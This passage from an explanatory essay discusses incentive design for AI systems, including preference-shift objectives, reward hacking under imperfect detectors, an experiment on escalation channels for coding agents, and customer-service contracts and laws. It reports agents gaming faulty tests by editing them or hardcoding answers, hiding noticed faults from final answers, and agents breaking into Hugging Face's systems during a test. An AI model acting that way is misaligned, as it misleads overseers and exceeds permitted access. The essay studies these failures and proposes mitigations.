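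But the sum counts a lasting change again at every step. If a recommendation leads someone to take up painting, every week she keeps painting uses up more of the budget, so over a long enough period the rule permits only temporary changes. The formula also compares averages. If a company applied it to all its users together, a feed that pushed half of them to the left and half to the right could register no influence.

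The paper leaves designers to choose the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline, and it reports no experiments. But it suggests that the baseline should depend on the setting. For educational software, the right baseline might be a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about.

Experiments support the two 2022 methods, but only with simulated users. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) later tested a simpler penalty in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They penalized a small language model whenever an imperfect detector flagged cheating, and in most runs the model learned to cheat anyway. This is also a problem for the fine formula, which treats *q* as fixed, because training can lower *q* by finding behavior that the detector misses.

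### Three stricter objectives

In their later paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues compare three objectives that build the protection into the goal itself.

| Objective | What it asks of the system |
|---|---|
| Natural-shift reward | Do what the person would have wanted at each step had the system done nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfy her current wants, but only in ways that leave her preferences developing exactly as they would have without the system |
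| Unambiguous desirability | Do only what every possible version of her considers at least as good as inaction |

Natural-shift reward improves on freezing a person's first preferences. If Charlie would have come to question his unhealthy patterns of thought after a few months on his own, a therapy chatbot with this objective would stop encouraging them at that point. But if he would never have questioned them, the chatbot would encourage them indefinitely. Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the assistant, so an assistant with this objective would also push him into that life, even though he would hate it.

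The other two objectives can rule out almost everything. For example, Diana doesn't want her AI trainer's nudges when she is tired but welcomes them once she has energy. With the same scores as Bob's, her tired and energetic selves would judge three ten-step plans as follows.

| Plan | Tired Diana | Energetic Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Never nudge | +100 | −1,000 |
| Nudge once, then stop | −10 | −800 |
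| Nudge at every step | −1,000 | +1,000 |

Constrained real-time reward forbids even one nudge, because a nudge would make Diana energetic and inaction would not. Unambiguous desirability also forbids it, because Diana prefers inaction when she is tired, by 100 to −10. The trainer can satisfy either rule only by doing nothing, which makes it useless to its buyer.

Unambiguous desirability is slightly more flexible than constrained real-time reward. If tired Diana scored a suggested five-minute walk at 11 and being left alone at 10, and energetic Diana liked the suggestion too, the trainer could make it. Under constrained real-time reward, the trainer still couldn't suggest the walk if it changed her mood.

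The veto also extends to versions of a person that only the system could create. Suppose Alice asks her assistant for help with her diet, but if it soothed her, she would then rather have no assistant than one that encourages her to eat well. The soothed Alice can veto the help, even if the assistant never actually soothes her.

*Constructive Alignment* objects that a rule that always permits doing nothing will often recommend it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is very cautious, but suggest that if every action a system could take would be unacceptable to some version of its user, its developers should ask whether to build it. That seems reasonable for a feed that makes people believe in conspiracies, but it is a poor argument against a fitness trainer, whose customers pay to be pushed when they are tired and would rather not exercise.

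### Making honest failure cheap

A system has less reason to hide a failure if the penalty for admitting it is small. Suppose a broken tool makes some of the help desk's requests impossible to serve. For each one, the desk can admit the failure and lose *h* points, or eliminate the request, lose 1 point and risk the fine. If auditors catch one elimination in ten, the desk loses less on average by admitting the failure once the fine exceeds 10 × (*h* − 1) points.

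| Cost of admitting failure | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 190 |
| 7 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 |

The last row needs the smallest fine, but it would lead the desk to call easy requests impossible, because admitting failure would cost 3 and serving a request costs 6. Raising the cost of admitting failure to 7 avoids this, because serving a request then costs less whenever the desk can do it.

The booking chatbot's developers could easily have lowered *h*. The software recorded every failed booking, so they could have given honest admissions of failure a neutral score instead of using the user's angry rating. Admissions would then not have been the lowest-scored examples in training.

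In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested a related idea on coding agents built on eight recent AI models. The agents worked on nine programming problems with faulty automated tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. An agent could cheat by editing the tests or by writing the expected answers directly into its program.

Some agents had an *escalation channel*, a tool for reporting a suspected fault to an independent authority instead of carrying on. Some had a written policy that prohibited both kinds of cheating, and some had the channel and the policy. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

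| What the agents had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence telling them not to cheat | 16.9% |
| Escalation channel | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Channel and policy | 5.3% |

With both measures, six of the eight models never cheated. The other two, Google's Gemini models, still did, and one of them cheated more with either measure alone than with neither.

Agents did not use the channel as an excuse to give up. They solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault in the tests.

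The agents could always have mentioned a fault in their final answer, without any special tool, but they often noticed a problem and didn't report it. Across all conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but in their final answers in only 12%.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the channel very well. Agents with the channel were also told that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", so part of the improvement may come from that advice. All nine problems came from one benchmark. Gomez also counted any edit to the tests as cheating, although in more than a third of the cheating runs with the channel, the policy, both or neither, the agent edited the tests and also submitted a correct solution.

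Agents with no honest way to abandon a task have caused problems outside benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that faced impossible tasks in a cybersecurity test looked for workarounds and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gomez, OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the contributing patterns. OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

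### Writing better contracts

A business could refuse to pay for any resolution that the customer hasn't confirmed. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations with Intercom's Fin, customers confirmed 300 resolutions and left without replying after another 400 answers. Under this rule, the business would pay $297 instead of $693. It would pay nothing for the customers who gave up, but also nothing for the 300 silent customers whose problems Fin had solved. Intercom would have to charge $2.31 per confirmed resolution to earn the same amount, and Fin might start repeatedly asking customers for confirmation.

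Paying according to a follow-up sample would avoid both problems. Each month the business could phone some of the silent customers, estimate how many of the 400 still had their problem, and pay for the rest. If a quarter of them did, the business would pay for 600 resolutions in all, and a price of about $1.16 would leave Intercom's income unchanged. Intercom would then gain nothing by making an employee harder to reach. The two companies would have to agree on who makes the calls, since either could profit from a biased sample.

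A contract can also charge the firm more than its fee for a mistake. In the WISeR example, a firm gained an average of $65 from wrongly refusing a valid request, because the doctor had only a 20% chance of getting the refusal reversed. To cancel that gain, Medicare would have to charge the firm $325 for each reversal, on top of the lost $100 fee. This charge would be unfair when the doctor had left out a document, so someone would have to check why each refusal was reversed. The firm would also have a new reason to resist reversals.

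### A legal right to reach a person

Contracts between a business and its vendor rarely protect customers, but laws can. For example, Meta promised a shorter reporting form, and the European Commission made that promise binding.

Spain's official gazette, the BOE, published a customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, it covers large companies and providers of basic services, and includes minimum standards, evaluations and sanctions. Qué!'s *El BOE obliga a atender las llamadas de atención al cliente* (2026) reports that companies must answer 95% of customer-service calls within three minutes, and its *El BOE fija el tiempo máximo de espera al teléfono* (2026) reports that they must also offer help from a person.

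The law took effect on December 28, 2025, but companies have until December 28, 2026, to adapt (Salvador, 2026, *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*), so it is too early to know how well the law works.

A right to reach a person makes suppression harder because customers no longer have to find a way past the bot. The three-minute rule is easier to game because it sets a target for another indicator, waiting time. A company could answer every call within one minute using staff who have no authority to pay refunds, and the kettle customer still wouldn't get her $60.

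U.S. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. According to the National Law Review, companies would have to tell customers at the start of a conversation if they were dealing with an AI system or an agent abroad. Customers could then ask for a person in the United States, and companies would certify their compliance to the Federal Trade Commission every year. A House version has similar rules, most of which would start a year after the bill became law, according to congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*.

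GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), the official record of the bill's Senate version, lists no action after its referral to a committee on July 29, 2025. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Mitchell (2025), in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, reports that industry analysts warn the bill could cause more problems than it solves. One weakness is that it combines two aims, helping customers and keeping jobs in the country. A customer with a faulty kettle needs someone who can approve a refund, whether that person works in Ohio or Manila.

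Neither country's right to speak to a person helps much when a customer doesn't know she has a problem. The Vending-Bench customer who was promised a refund, for instance, would have had no reason to ask to speak to anyone.

### When a penalty stops good advice

Doctors who refuse antibiotics to patients with colds also end requests without fulfilling them. Suppose a regulator detects one in ten cases where a patient leaves a clinic without the drug she asked for, and fines the clinic 50 for each case it detects. Refusing the drug and honestly explaining why it won't help then costs the clinic an average of 5, while a useless prescription costs it nothing, so the clinic would learn to prescribe.

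The same thing can happen in training. Suppose a man enjoys gambling and would keep gambling if he never talked to a chatbot. A chatbot that persuades him to stop moves him away from both his initial and his baseline preferences, so a penalty on preference shifts penalizes it, just as it would penalize a chatbot that persuades a contented man to start gambling. If the gambler had asked for help quitting, developers could score the chatbot against that request, but many people who need such advice never ask for it.

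Heavy fines for wrong refusals could have a similar effect on Medicare's reviewers. A firm that risks $325 for refusing an injection and nothing for approving one has a good reason to approve injections that won't help. Medicare would again be paying for waste, and some patients would get spinal injections with no benefit.

Regulators can reduce the damage by penalizing unmet needs instead of unfulfilled requests. In the clinic's case, a second doctor could review the records of a random sample of patients who left without antibiotics, and the regulator could fine the clinic only for those who had a bacterial infection. Medicare could have independent clinicians review a sample of approvals as well as refusals, and fine firms for mistakes in either. Such reviews cost far more than counting refusals, and they work only where experts can agree on what the patient needed.
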